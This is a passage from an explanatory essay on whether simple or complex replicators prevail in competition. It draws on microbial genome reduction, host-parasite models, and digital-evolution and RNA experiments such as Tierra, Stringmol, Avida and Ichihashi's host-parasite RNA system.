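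In some lineages, selection has clearly increased complexity. Large brains use so much energy that they are unlikely to evolve unless they bring some benefit. Miconi cites the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who found that among primates the relative size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, correlates with the size of the social group but not with diet or range. This suggests that primates needed bigger brains to deal with one another.

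Respiration with oxygen is another example. It takes far more chemical machinery than fermentation, but it yields up to 36 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, per molecule of glucose, compared with two from fermentation. Organisms that live entirely without oxygen once dominated the Earth and now have a secondary role. Fermenters may still win in some cases when the two compete directly, because they use up food faster.

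More complex life may also have once replaced simpler life completely. All known cells depend on nucleic acids and proteins, a system too complicated to have arisen in one step, so simpler forms of life must have come before it. None of them survive. Miconi infers that more complex descendants displaced them by being better at capturing carbon and energy. The evidence is indirect, since nobody has seen these early forms, but if he is right, more complex life drove its simpler competitors extinct, which bacteria have never done to plants and animals.

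### Why bacteria and trees coexist

Two species that depend on the same limiting resource and use it in the same way can't coexist indefinitely in a constant, well-mixed environment. Ecologists call this the competitive exclusion principle. Suppose two microbes live on the same sugar. One can maintain its numbers with 2 milligrams per litre, while the other needs 5. The first keeps multiplying until it has reduced the sugar to 2 milligrams per litre, and by then the second is dying faster than it divides.

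The winner is whichever species can survive on the lower level of sugar. It may be the simpler one, because it has less machinery to maintain, or the more complex one, because its extra machinery helps it collect sugar.

Two species can both survive on two limiting resources if each is better at living on one of them. The conditions and resources that a species needs make up its niche. Trees get their energy from light, while most soil bacteria get theirs by breaking down organic matter, much of it from plants. Their niches partly overlap, since roots and soil bacteria both take up nitrogen. But a bacterium can't do what a tree does, and most of the world's bacteria are deep underground, where there is no light and trees can't live.

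The selection equation gives another reason to think that bacteria and complex animals aren't direct competitors. The two have coexisted for about 600 million years. If they had been competing for one resource in the same way, even a tiny difference in growth rates would have eliminated one of them long ago.

The survival of bacteria refutes the idea that complex organisms always replace simple ones. Darwin had already rejected that idea, asking what advantage an intestinal worm or an earthworm would gain from being highly organised. The survival of trees is equally good evidence that simple organisms don't always replace complex ones. Neither fact shows which would win if a simple and a complex competitor had to share a niche. They also don't rule out a future competitor, simple or complex, that could live in many niches at once.

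Light is perhaps the closest thing to a resource that simple and complex organisms both compete for, and which design does better depends on the environment. On land, wood lets trees grow taller than their neighbours and get more light. In the open ocean, plants have nowhere to root, and scarce nutrients favour small cells such as the SAR11 bacteria. Single cells capture most of the light there.

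### Lineages that became simpler

Many lineages have done well after losing complex parts. Dust mites evolved to be so small that they lost much of their digestive system, including the stomach, and must eat the same piece of food several times. Some populations of the cavefish *Astyanax* have lost their eyes, while others have only partly lost them. Salamanders and certain bats have simpler brains than their ancestors.

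These cases don't show that the simpler form would beat the complex one elsewhere. A blind fish does well in a dark cave because eyes are useless there, but it hasn't displaced its sighted relatives in the rivers outside.

Miconi also compares living primates. Many great apes are close to extinction, while macaques, which have simpler brains, are the most widespread primate genus. But this comparison only favors simpler brains if he leaves out humans, who outweigh all wild mammals combined by almost nine to one. In comparisons like this, either side can find a pair of species that supports its view.

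The largest loss of complexity he describes is in cancers that spread from one animal to another. At least twice, once in dogs and once in Tasmanian devils, a mammal's tumour cells have become single-celled parasites that pass between hosts by contact. The dog lineage has survived for at least several centuries. The parasites live only in dogs and Tasmanian devils, so they still depend on the kind of complex animal they evolved from.

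## Can simple parasites replace the hosts they depend on?

Critics of the idea that simple agents win argue that many of the simplest replicators are simple because something else performs some of the functions they need, so they can never make up the whole population. For example, the tumours that pass between dogs have lost nearly everything that makes up a dog, but they couldn't survive without dogs.

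### The dependence argument

The argument's premise is that a parasite can't multiply without machinery that only its hosts make. A population consisting entirely of the parasite would therefore be unable to copy itself and would die out.

This conclusion still allows parasites to outnumber their hosts, as viruses outnumber cells, or to drive their hosts extinct and then die out themselves. Sometimes a parasite can also get the machinery it needs from something other than a host. Spiegelman's RNA replicated without a host because the experimenters supplied the enzyme.

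### How much a cell can lose

Viruses are the most familiar example of dependence. They have no ribosomes, the structures in which cells build proteins, so they have to use a cell's. The virus Qβ has only about 4,200 letters of RNA. But pandoraviruses, which infect amoebae, have up to about 2.5 million letters of DNA, more than the free-living SAR11 bacteria.

Microsporidia, single-celled relatives of fungi, live inside animal cells. Their smallest genomes have about 2.3 million letters, compared with 12 million for baker's yeast. They can't use oxygen to produce energy as most animals and fungi do, and they take ATP directly from the host cell.

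One archaeon appears to have lost far more. *A cellular entity retaining only its replicative core* (Harada, Nishimura and colleagues, 2025 preprint) reports a genome of only 238,000 letters, less than half the length of the smallest archaeal genome known before. The researchers found it while sequencing all the DNA associated with a single plankton cell, and named the organism *Sukunaarchaeum mirabile*. It has genes for copying DNA and making proteins, including genes for its own ribosomes, but virtually no recognisable genes for metabolism, so it must get its nutrients and building materials from another cell.

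According to Quanta Magazine's *A Cell So Minimal That It Challenges Definitions of Life* (2025), the group first suspected their software had mistaken a fragment for a whole genome. Other sequencing methods and programs then produced the same closed circle of DNA. But nobody has seen the organism under a microscope or identified its host. The microbial ecologist Puri López-García also raised the slim possibility that some of its unfamiliar genes are metabolic genes that have changed too much to be recognized.

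*Sukunaarchaeum* is probably a parasite, since it seems to offer its host nothing. Other cells with tiny genomes help their hosts. *Carsonella*, a bacterium that lives inside sap-feeding insects, has a genome of about 160,000 letters, and *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* reports that it has 213 genes. It raises its host's fitness by making amino acids that the insect can't get from sap, so it isn't a parasite. But it has lost much of its ability to reproduce on its own, and it depends on its host just as heavily as a parasite does.

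*Vidania*, which lives in insects called planthoppers, has the smallest known genomes of any bacteria, excluding structures such as mitochondria that descend from bacteria. Michalik, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses*, found two strains with genomes of 50,141 and 52,460 DNA letters. Both descend from an ancestor with about three times as much DNA, and their genomes shrank independently in insect lineages that separated about 263 million years ago. Each can still make one amino acid, phenylalanine, for the insect, which probably uses it to harden its outer covering.

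These bacteria have lost functions that most biologists would consider essential to a cell. *How do bacterial endosymbionts work with so few genes?* (McCutcheon, Garber and colleagues, 2024) compared the genes of many bacteria that live inside other organisms. Almost none with genomes shorter than about 400,000 DNA letters can build their own outer envelope. Those with genomes shorter than about 200,000 letters also start to lose parts of the machinery for making proteins.

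The missing parts must come from the host, though biologists are still working out how. In *A bacterial endosymbiont with a highly reduced genome forms extensive membrane contact*, Leprich, Aaron and colleagues (2026) imaged a whole insect cell containing *Tremblaya*, a bacterium with no recognisable genes for making lipids, the main material of membranes. About 53% of the host's mitochondria were touching the bacterium, at junctions like those a cell's own compartments use to exchange materials.

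For comparison, the smallest designed genome with which a bacterium can grow on its own in rich medium has 531,000 letters.

| Organism | Genome (letters) | What it does for its host | What it appears to have lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sukunaarchaeum* | 238,000 | Nothing known | Nearly all metabolism |
| *Carsonella* | About 160,000 | Makes amino acids | Much of its ability to reproduce alone |
| *Tremblaya* | About 139,000 | Makes nutrients | All genes for building its envelope |
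| *Vidania*, smallest strain | 50,141 | Makes one amino acid | Most genes for copying its own DNA |

### Losing genes by selection and by chance

A tiny genome doesn't show that being small was an advantage. Selection favours losing a gene if cells without it grow faster, but a useful gene can also disappear through drift. *The Black Queen Hypothesis* (Morris, Lenski and Zinser, 2012) attributes the shrinking of genomes inside hosts to drift, and the shrinking in SAR11 and *Prochlorococcus* to selection. Later evidence weakens the case for selection in *Prochlorococcus*.

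Drift is strong in bacteria like *Vidania* because only a small sample of them passes from a mother insect to her young. If this keeps the effective population at around a hundred, a mutation can spread by chance despite a disadvantage of up to about 1% per generation. The bacteria also don't exchange DNA, so a lineage that loses a gene can't get it back from another. Each time the least damaged lineage happens to die out, the population is permanently worse off. Biologists call this Muller's ratchet.

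Selection among the insects limits the damage. An insect whose bacteria stop feeding it leaves fewer offspring, so its bacteria leave fewer descendants. Michalik and colleagues think this is why many of these genomes have stayed stable for so long. They link the largest losses to changes in what the insect needed, such as a new diet or the arrival of another microbe that made the same nutrients.

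Fungi, which are more complex, have repeatedly replaced the stripped-down bacteria inside planthoppers and related insects. Every planthopper in the survey that lacked both of its ancient bacterial partners carried such a fungus.

### The Black Queen hypothesis

Free-living microbes can also depend on functions that others perform. Morris and colleagues named their hypothesis about this dependence after the queen of spades in the card game hearts. The card carries penalty points, so players usually try to leave it to someone else, but somebody has to take it.

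The hypothesis concerns functions that use up a cell's resources and are "leaky", meaning that neighbouring cells get some of the benefit. *Vesicle-associated exudates from Alteromonas enhance growth and survival of Prochlorococcus* gives the examples of removing poisons from the water and releasing molecules that collect iron. A cell that loses the genes for such a function saves those resources and still gets part of the benefit, so it outgrows its neighbours as long as enough of them still perform the function.

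The original example was catalase, an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide, which damages cells. *Prochlorococcus* has no catalase, and Morris and colleagues note that streamlined strains survive this kind of damage much less well than a related bacterium. In the sea, other microbes remove enough peroxide for *Prochlorococcus* to flourish. *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* reports that even competing microbes help protect it.

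Suppose that making catalase slows a cell's growth by 1%. Suppose also that peroxide slows the growth of non-makers by 10% when no cell makes the enzyme, and that this loss falls steadily to zero as makers rise to 10% of the population. When makers are 5% of the population, non-makers lose 5% of their growth, so makers grow faster and their share increases. When makers are 10%, non-makers lose nothing and outgrow them. The two types balance when makers are 9% of the population, because peroxide then also slows non-makers by 1%.

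This balance exists only because the makers get some protection that the others don't. If the benefit were shared equally, cells without the enzyme would always grow 1% faster, and the makers would disappear even though every cell depended on them. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* also cautions that losing a gene can be an advantage without leading to stable coexistence.

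The function may also come from an unrelated species that doesn't compete with the cells that dropped it. *Less Is More* explains that those cells then no longer need their ancestors and can replace them. A microbe that performs every shared function itself grows more slowly, but *The pan-genome as a shared genomic resource* points out that it still has all the necessary genes if a population crash leaves it without helpers.

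### A model of hosts and parasites

A small model shows why depending on a host isn't enough to keep the host alive. Hosts take up a share H of the available space, parasites take up a share P, and a share S is free. Hosts release a copying enzyme into a well-mixed pool, where it copies hosts at rate a and parasites at rate b. Both decay at rate m. Making a copy requires enzyme, something to copy and free space, so

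dH/dt = a × H × H × S − m × H

dP/dt = b × H × P × S − m × P

Dividing each equation by the type's own share gives its growth rate: a × H × S − m for hosts and b × H × S − m for parasites. By the selection equation, the log of P/H changes at the difference between them:

(b − a) × H × S

A parasite that has dropped the genes for the enzyme is shorter than its host, so the enzyme will usually copy it faster, making b greater than a. When b is greater than a, parasites gain on hosts for as long as any hosts and free space remain. The two can't coexist stably, because the hosts' copying rate, a × H × S, and the parasites', b × H × S, would both have to equal the loss rate, m, which is impossible when a and b differ. As parasites fill the space and hosts become scarcer, the supply of enzyme falls until neither type can replace its losses and both die out.

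For example, let a = 1, b = 2 and m = 0.16. Without parasites, hosts settle at 80% of the space. If one parasite then appears for every million hosts, parasites take roughly thirteen average lifetimes to fill a fifth of the space. Once they fill more than that, hosts decay faster than the enzyme can copy them, however many hosts there are. The parasites keep spreading for a while, but their extinction is already inevitable.

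Selection doesn't prevent this. A parasite that used less of the enzyme would make the hosts last longer, but in a well-mixed pool, parasites that used more would benefit equally and multiply faster. The dependence argument is right that parasites can't persist alone, but in the model both parasites and hosts can die out.

### When rarity protects hosts

In the model, hosts depend on the shared enzyme as much as parasites do, so they gain no advantage over parasites by becoming rare. If each host instead keeps its enzyme and uses it to copy itself, while a parasite has to encounter a host before it can use any, the host's growth rate becomes a × S − m, which no longer depends on the number of other hosts. The parasite's growth rate is still b × H × S − m.

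With the same numbers as before, hosts now settle at 50% of the space and parasites at 34%, leaving 16% free. When hosts become rare, parasites find fewer of them and decline, which frees space for the hosts to recover. If b rises from 2 to 10, the hosts' share falls to 10% and the parasites' share rises to 74%. Parasites then outnumber hosts by more than seven to one but still don't replace them.

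Infectious diseases can fade for the same reason. If each infected animal infects three others at full host density, it infects about one when two-thirds of the hosts are gone. Below that density, the disease declines. This assumes that contacts fall in proportion to the number of hosts, which isn't true of every disease.

Other well-mixed models also allow coexistence. Spirov (2023), in *Co-evolution of replicators and their parasites*, describes work by Berezovskaya and colleagues, who found a stable mixture of hosts and parasites when the parasite's copying depended only on the supply of hosts, not on the room left in the environment.

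### Space, compartments and resistance

Spatial structure can protect hosts even when they share their enzyme. If replicators interact only with their neighbours, parasites use up the hosts around them and then die out locally. Hosts from elsewhere can spread into the empty space before parasites reach it. This often produces a moving wave, with hosts advancing at the front and parasites destroying them from behind.

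Compartments such as droplets or cell membranes work in a similar way. Parasites ruin the compartments they get into, while hosts in clean compartments keep multiplying. If the contents then mix and divide into new compartments, most of the hosts come from the clean ones. The share of clean compartments depends heavily on how many parasites get in each time. If parasites enter droplets at random, about 37% of droplets contain none when the average is one per droplet, but fewer than 1% do when the average is five.

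Eigen and his colleagues proposed compartments to protect a hypercycle, a ring of replicators in which each helps to copy the next. A parasitic replicator, which receives this help but gives none, can destroy the hypercycle. Enclosing hypercycles in separate membranes lets selection favour those without parasites.

Hosts can also evolve resistance, and it doesn't have to be perfect. In the model with shared enzyme, parasites decline if resistance lowers b just below a, even if it also slows the host's own copying. For example, they decline if resistance lowers a from 1 to 0.9 and b from 2 to 0.8.

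Resistance has trouble spreading in a well-mixed pool, though, because a more selective enzyme helps every host, including those that don't produce it. In a structured population, the enzyme mostly copies nearby hosts, which are often relatives that produce the same enzyme.

### Parasites in Tierra

Tierra, Ray's digital world, shows that parasites and hosts can persist together without anyone designing their relationship. Its early parasites had only 45 instructions, compared with 80 in the original program, because they ran a neighbour's copying code. They didn't damage the host's code, but they took up memory that the host's offspring could have used.

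A Tierra host copies itself whether or not other hosts are nearby, while a parasite needs a host within reach. This makes Tierra closer to the model in which rarity protects hosts than to the model with a shared enzyme. According to Spirov, most of Ray's experiments led to an arms race in which hosts evolved resistance and parasites evolved ways around it.

Some programs then began to exploit the parasites. When a parasite tried to copy itself with the code of one of these "hyperparasites", the hyperparasite used the parasite's processing time to copy its own genome instead. Later hyperparasites could reproduce only with one another's help, which allowed cheaters with no copying code of their own to exploit the cooperation.

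### Stringmol's growing replicators

Stringmol, another digital world, resembles the shared-enzyme model more closely. A Stringmol program can't copy itself, but it can copy another program that binds to it. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, explain that programs are copied one instruction at a time, which should favour short programs. A program that loses its copying code but can still bind to a copier becomes a parasite.

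In early experiments, any two programs could meet, and short parasites quickly drove whole populations extinct. Hickinbotham and colleagues later placed the programs on a grid of 12,500 cells, where each could interact only with its immediate neighbours. They ran this version 20 times, starting with a replicator 65 symbols long. Twelve populations died out, but eight survived for the full two million time steps, so the grid made survival more likely.

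Average program length fell at first in seven of the eight surviving runs. In the second half, both length and copying time increased in most runs. Populations generally grew as well, so the longer programs weren't simply accumulating useless code.

The researchers examined one run in detail to find out why. Its replicators had evolved a step in which a program rewrote itself before copying its partner. This step reduced the parasites' advantage, even though it looks wasteful. Suppose a host takes 60 steps to copy and a parasite takes 30. If the extra step adds 60 to both, copying takes 120 steps for the host and 90 for the parasite. The parasite's speed advantage falls from 100% to 33%.

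The replicators also evolved a way to check their partners. A replicator first passed control to its partner, and copying began only if the partner had the code to pass control back. Short parasites without this code weren't copied, and while the failed attempt occupied them, they couldn't exploit other replicators.

New parasites with the necessary code then appeared, usually as mutants of the replicators rather than descendants of earlier parasites. The replicators added further checks. By 1.5 million steps, a parasite that could pass them was not much shorter than its host, and only 323 of 5,671 reactions were parasitic.

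Once parasites were rare, the checks brought little benefit, and selection favoured faster copying again. The replicators lost some of their defences, and parasites returned. Complexity rose and fell with the threat from parasites, at least in this run. Hosts in the digital world Avida and in RNA experiments have also become more complex under pressure from parasites.

In Stringmol, the pressure that shortened the programs also produced parasites, which made longer programs worthwhile. This counts against the idea that copying speed must eventually eliminate everything else. However, Stringmol is a hand-designed world, and the later trend comes only from populations that survived the first wave of parasites.

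### Parasites that exterminate their hosts

Rarity protects a host species only if its parasites can't survive elsewhere. A parasite that infects several species can persist in a tolerant one and keep spreading to a vulnerable one until the last vulnerable individual dies. A parasite that survives for a while outside any host can also wipe out a host species.

The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* infects the skin of hundreds of amphibian species, some of which carry it without much harm, and its spores can swim through water to find new hosts. By the usual estimates, it has contributed to declines in about 500 amphibian species, about 90 of which appear to have gone extinct. Some biologists dispute these numbers because, for many of the species, there is little direct evidence that the fungus caused the decline.

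Even so, the fungus is strong evidence that a simple parasite can eliminate much more complex hosts. This is dominance by exclusion rather than replacement, because the fungus doesn't eat the insects that the frogs ate or fill the frogs' role in the food web, and it still needs other amphibians. A parasite with many host species can outlast any one of them, but if it exterminated them all, it would be in the same position as the parasites in the model.

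### Simple competitors that don't need a host

The dependence argument doesn't apply to simple agents that do all the necessary work themselves. Tierra's self-copying 22-instruction program, less than half the length of the early parasites, could have filled the whole memory and still been able to copy itself. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect a complex program to survive competition with such a simple one.

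Most living things depend on others. SAR11 bacteria copy themselves, but they feed on organic matter that other organisms produce, so they couldn't be the only life in the sea. They could still displace a more complex microbe that ate the same food, as long as something else kept producing that food. Whether a simple competitor could replace a more complex organism depends on whether it needs that particular organism.

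Complex organisms depend on others too. Planthoppers can't make all the amino acids they need, and many get the rest from bacteria with some of the smallest genomes known. Animals in general rely on plants and microbes for food, while many microbes could live without animals. If dependence alone determined which organisms could fill the world, many bacteria would be more able to do so than animals.

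## When is extra complexity worth its cost?

Even when parts depend on one another, an extra part is worth having only if it adds more to growth than copying and running it take away. That balance can change with the environment. Suppose a new enzyme lets a bacterium digest a second sugar, which raises its growth rate by 3%, while making the enzyme lowers it by 1%. Bacteria with the enzyme then grow 2% faster than the rest, and by the selection equation they will take over if nothing else changes. If the second sugar becomes so scarce that it adds only 0.5%, the bacteria without the enzyme will take over instead.

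The reasoning behind the error threshold also applies to a single function, because a copying error can break it at any of the positions it needs. Suppose a function needs k instructions, the chance of miscopying each one is u, and the function raises the number of copies by a share s. It can hold its own against programs that lack it only if

(1 + s) × (1 − u)^k > 1

With an error rate of 1% per instruction, a function that needs 20 instructions survives intact in 82% of copies, so it has to raise the number of copies by more than 22% to offset the loss. A function that needs five instructions has to raise it by only about 5%. At an error rate of 0.1%, the 20-instruction function has to raise it by about 2%.

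Neither condition favours simple or complex agents in general. The benefit of extra complexity varies most, because it depends on the agent's surroundings. This benefit is easier to study in digital organisms and test-tube RNA, where experimenters can set the rewards and add or remove competitors.

### Information about a fixed environment

Adami and colleagues argue that in an unchanging environment, the genomes of asexual organisms must accumulate information. Mutations that add useful information spread, while those that destroy it lower their carriers' fitness, so the carriers' descendants die out. If the population is large enough that chance can't eliminate every intact copy, information can rise but not fall. Adami and colleagues compare selection to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary gatekeeper that lets only fast-moving molecules through a door.

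They tested this with 3,600 of their self-copying programs on a grid in the digital world Avida. The estimated information rose in steps, each beginning when a better program drove out its predecessors. The estimate was briefly too high after every step, because useless instructions had spread along with the useful ones and took time to vary again.

The argument holds only if an organism's fitness depends on its own genome alone, which excludes parasites and rivals that evolve in response. It can also fail when organisms reproduce sexually, because sex can let harmful mutations build up, or when the environment changes, because old information can become useless. The environment must also contain information that is useful to the organism. Adami and colleagues cite Spiegelman's RNA, which shrank when experimenters supplied the enzyme that copied it, as an example of what happens when the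 environment contains very little such information.

Even when all the conditions hold, the argument predicts only the direction in which complexity will change, not how far, because a population can run out of improvements within reach. The experiment also made the burden of carrying new information unusually small. Genome length was fixed and the original program was mostly nonsense, so a useful routine replaced junk and took no extra time to copy.

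### Useful parts

A complex function may have a large net benefit once it works and still never evolve, because a half-finished version has no benefit. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier Avida experiment in which Lenski and colleagues (2003) tested this with a function called EQU. EQU compares two binary numbers and returns a 1 wherever their digits match.

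The programs had only one built-in logic operation, NAND, which returns a 0 where both digits are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. Any other logic function has to combine NANDs, so the smallest number of NANDs it needs is a convenient measure of its complexity. The experiment used nine functions:

| Functions | NANDs needed |
|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 |
| AND, ORN | 2 |
| OR, ANDN | 3 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 |
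| EQU | 5 |

The shortest program for EQU needs nearly 20 instructions that must work together exactly. With 28 instructions to choose from, as in the runs by Adami and colleagues, a given sequence of 20 has about one chance in 10²⁹ of turning up at random. Many longer programs also compute EQU, but random search would still be a poor way to find one.

When Lenski and colleagues rewarded all nine functions with extra processing time, giving more for harder ones, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. It evolved only when simpler functions were rewarded too. A program that computes AND already has some of the pieces of EQU, and selection keeps them because AND is rewarded. Without that reward, the pieces are a burden with no benefit, and selection tends to remove them before the rest evolve. Populations can sometimes get through a few worse designs in a row, but a long series of steps without any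 reward is much harder to get through.

### Parasites in Avida

Zaman and colleagues asked whether parasites could replace those rewards. Their hosts needed a single resource and could obtain it by performing any of the nine functions. A hard function brought in no more of the resource than an easy one and might slow copying. All populations started with NOT, one of the two easiest functions, so based on resources and copying speed alone, selection should not have favored a change.

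A parasite could infect a host if they shared at least one function, and it then took 80% of the host's processing time. The researchers ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without, each for about 8,000 generations at the original program's speed. They scored each host by the number of NANDs its hardest function needs and averaged the scores over the population.

EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of those without. Average complexity rose much faster with parasites and reached a much higher level. It also rose a little without them. The researchers attribute that small rise to Gould's "left wall", a lower limit on complexity, because no organism simpler than those performing NOT could reproduce.

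An arms race doesn't explain the extra complexity in this world. A harder function gives a host no general protection, because a parasite that performs EQU infects EQU hosts as easily as one that performs NOT infects NOT hosts. Hosts and parasites could have cycled between two easy functions indefinitely.

The circles didn't last because the parasites kept their old abilities. Most hosts performed only one function, but many parasites came to perform four or five, including ones that most hosts had abandoned. A host that returned to an old function met parasites that could still use it. To escape, it needed a function that few parasites had, and once the easy ones were taken, only hard ones remained. This explanation depends on the list of functions being short. If there were thousands of equally easy functions, hosts could keep moving among them without becoming more complex.

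Several controls support the explanation. In one, the researchers used a single host and a single parasite at a time. They picked a mutant host that resisted the parasite, then a mutant parasite that could infect that host, and so on for 50 rounds. This removed the variety of parasites that had preserved the old abilities, and hosts became no more complex than hosts that evolved without parasites.

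In another control, hosts faced a diverse set of parasites that the researchers had frozen halfway through an earlier run. In a third, they faced a replay of parasite populations from an earlier run, which changed over time but didn't respond to the hosts. Hosts in both controls became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites evolved in response to them.

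Mutations that swapped one function for another in a single step were also more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. These mutations let hosts escape the parasites without passing through a stage in which they performed both functions and were vulnerable to twice as many infections.

In a 2026 preprint, *Endosymbiotic mutualism can constrain host diversity and evolved complexity*, Kelley, Hillary and colleagues repeated the comparison in a different digital world, Symbulation. EQU evolved in 16 of 50 populations with parasites, while hosts without parasites evolved only the simplest functions. The infected hosts went through fewer generations (about 8,600, against 11,600 for uninfected hosts), so extra time to evolve doesn't explain their greater complexity.

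### Predicting an environment and a host

*How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life* (Seoane and Solé, 2019) reduces the problem to guessing bits. The environment is a loop of random ones and zeros. An agent lands somewhere on the loop and guesses as many of the following bits as its memory holds. Its first guess is the most common bit in the environment, and each later guess is the bit that most often follows the ones it has just got right. After a mistake, it starts again from its first guess.

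An agent with n bits of memory pays a cost c for every guess and earns a reward r for every correct one. If it's right a share p of the time, its net gain is

n × (p × r − c)

An agent that spends c on each guess and gains r for each correct one survives, on average, only if its chance p of guessing right is greater than c/r. Random bits on a short loop are partly predictable because the loop rarely contains equal numbers of ones and zeros. On a loop of 30 bits, an agent that always guesses the more common bit is right about 57% of the time, so it survives if c is 55% of r and starves if c is 60% of r. Agents with more memory are right more often, so they can survive at higher values of c/r.

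However, an agent with more memory must save up proportionally more resources before it can reproduce. Seoane and Solé find that when each guess uses few resources, the simplest agents do well because they reach the amount they need sooner. As guesses use more resources, the average survivor becomes more complex, until the environment is too harsh for any agent to survive.

Scarcity makes it more valuable to save resources, but also to be good at getting food. In the model, extra memory improves accuracy enough in harsh conditions to justify the resources it uses. A gene that a bacterium no longer needs brings no such benefit, so scarcity favours losing it. The model's result is therefore compatible with the usual explanation for streamlined ocean bacteria, which is that scarcity favours the smaller genome, although the two seem to conflict.

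Parasites in the model live by predicting their hosts, and each host loses what its parasite gains. Even a one-bit parasite that never reproduced or evolved made the surviving hosts much more complex, because simple hosts are easier to predict. But it also lowered the cost per guess at which the whole population died out, complex hosts included.

When parasites could evolve too, hosts and parasites sometimes grew more complex together with no sign of slowing down. The researchers stopped these runs when an agent's memory became longer than the environment. In other runs, complexity stayed level for long periods, and in some it suddenly collapsed. After a collapse, complex hosts could live alongside simple parasites for hundreds of generations before complexity began to rise again.

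Seoane and Solé take these results as evidence against Gould's view that complexity can grow without selection favoring it. The results do show that selection can strongly favor complexity, but the model's assumptions help complex agents. Every agent gets the best possible set of guesses for its memory size, whereas organisms have to find good designs by mutation. Complexity also kept growing only if parasites needed far fewer resources than their hosts to run and reproduce.

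Hosts could also evade parasites by behaving erratically. In one test, ten-bit hosts reversed some of their guesses at random. Parasites that gained little per correct guess died even without this, and those that gained a lot survived even on completely random hosts. When the gain was intermediate, a moderate amount of randomness eliminated the parasites, but the host also made more mistakes about its own environment. Random behaviour counts as complex if complexity means the length of the shortest description, but it takes hardly any extra machinery, so an agent under attack doesn't always need a more elaborate design.

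### RNA that encodes its own enzyme

Norikazu Ichihashi's group at the University of Tokyo has run the closest laboratory counterpart to these digital experiments. The group used the same copying enzyme as Spiegelman, but its RNA had to carry the gene for the enzyme's catalytic part. The researchers still supplied the machinery that turns genes into proteins, which they took from *E. coli*.

Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, report the first 120 rounds. They started with identical RNA strands, about 2,040 letters long, inside water droplets in oil. Each droplet was about two thousandths of a millimetre across. In every round, they kept the droplets warm for five hours, replaced 80% of them with fresh droplets without RNA, and stirred hard so that droplets merged and split.

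Parasites appeared within two rounds. They were about 220 letters long and had lost the enzyme's gene but kept the ends that the enzyme recognises. When a strand like this competed with the original host, the parasite multiplied about 200-fold and the host less than twofold. Hosts survived because they could still multiply in droplets without parasites.

For about 35 rounds, hosts and parasites rose and fell in turn. The hosts then became more abundant, probably because mutations in their enzyme made it worse at copying the parasites. A host from round 99 multiplied about 700-fold in competition with the early parasite. By then, longer parasites had appeared, first of about 1,000 letters and later of about 500. Both kept part of a site inside the gene where the enzyme can bind. The early parasites were already as short as they could be, so new ones could only find opportunities by carrying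 more sequence.

Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, continued the experiment to round 240, or 1,200 hours of copying in total. By the end, the population contained three lineages of hosts and two of parasites. Until about round 190, each host lineage swung between almost nothing and almost the whole host population. After that, all three stayed above 3%.

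The researchers then tested which enzymes copied which strands. At round 120, each of the two hosts they tested copied itself but not the other. By round 228, the enzyme of the Host 2 lineage copied all three hosts and both parasites. Host 1 could use either its own enzyme or Host 2's, and Host 3 relied largely on Host 2's. One parasite had become a specialist that only Host 2 copied, while the other was a generalist that all three hosts copied.

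Host 2 survived despite helping its rivals, and similar strands had already lasted more than 80 rounds. To find out how the types coexisted, the researchers put one strand from each of the five lineages into fresh droplets. Host 3 soon disappeared, but the other four survived for at least 22 rounds. A computer model that used the measured copying rates gave the same result. Host 3 may have needed a rarer strand that the researchers hadn't included, so the five types probably weren't the whole system.

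Removing one type from the model usually drove another extinct, and the parasites protected some of the hosts. Without the specialist parasite, Host 2 copied itself slightly faster than Host 1 and displaced it. Without the generalist, Host 1 displaced Host 2, and the specialist then died out too. In the laboratory, the researchers could confirm only the model's prediction that the specialist needs Host 2. In the other tests, the type they had left out soon reappeared.

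Two repeat runs produced a similar mixture of coexisting hosts and parasites with different mutations. They are weaker evidence than two fresh starts would be, because both branched off from the main experiment after about 75 rounds and so shared its early parasites and first stages of resistance.

In *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity*, Kamiura, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi (2022) used simulations to work out how such a group could build up. Two kinds of host alone rarely coexisted for 100 rounds, because one usually outcompeted the other. A host and a parasite coexisted under a much wider range of conditions. Adding a second parasite to that pair never led to lasting coexistence, but adding a second host often did, provided it resisted the parasite.

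In their measurements of the evolved RNA, the susceptible host copied itself at a rate of 2.3 (in their model's units) and copied the parasite at 6.7. The resistant host copied itself at only 2.0, but it didn't copy the parasite at all. If each host had relied only on its own enzyme, the resistant one would have lost in the absence of parasites. With parasites around, giving up some speed could be worthwhile.

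The community grew more complex, while the hosts the researchers sequenced were still about 2,000 letters long at the end and each still carried one gene. The experiment is good evidence that competition for the same supplies needn't leave only the fastest copier, even among molecules, but much weaker evidence that an individual replicator will gain machinery.

### Partners that keep hosts simple

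Other species don't always push a host towards complexity. Kelley and colleagues also gave their digital hosts mutualists, which live inside a host and help it. Each mutualist donated 75% of its processing time, which was worth four times as much to the host, but only if the two performed the same function. Harder functions earned more in this experiment, from 1 unit for NOT to 16 for EQU.

Every population without partners evolved at least one of the functions that need four NANDs. Of the 50 populations with mutualists, 48 stayed at the simplest level, even though they went through more generations. When the researchers removed the mutualists partway through a run, the hosts quickly became more complex.

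A rough calculation explains why the hosts stayed simple. Each organism received 16 processing steps at a time. A matched host got another 48 from its partner (75% of 16, times four), so it ran four times as fast as it would have alone. Switching to a function that needs two NANDs doubled the reward but lost the partner, which left the host with half its former income. The same calculation predicts fairly well what happened when the researchers changed the terms:

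| Terms | Host's speed with a matching partner | Reward for a two-NAND function, relative to NOT | Populations that stayed simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 times | 2 times | 48 of 50 |
| Harder functions earn double | 4 times | 4 times | 2 of 50 |
| Partner donates 50% | 3 times | 2 times | 50 of 50 |
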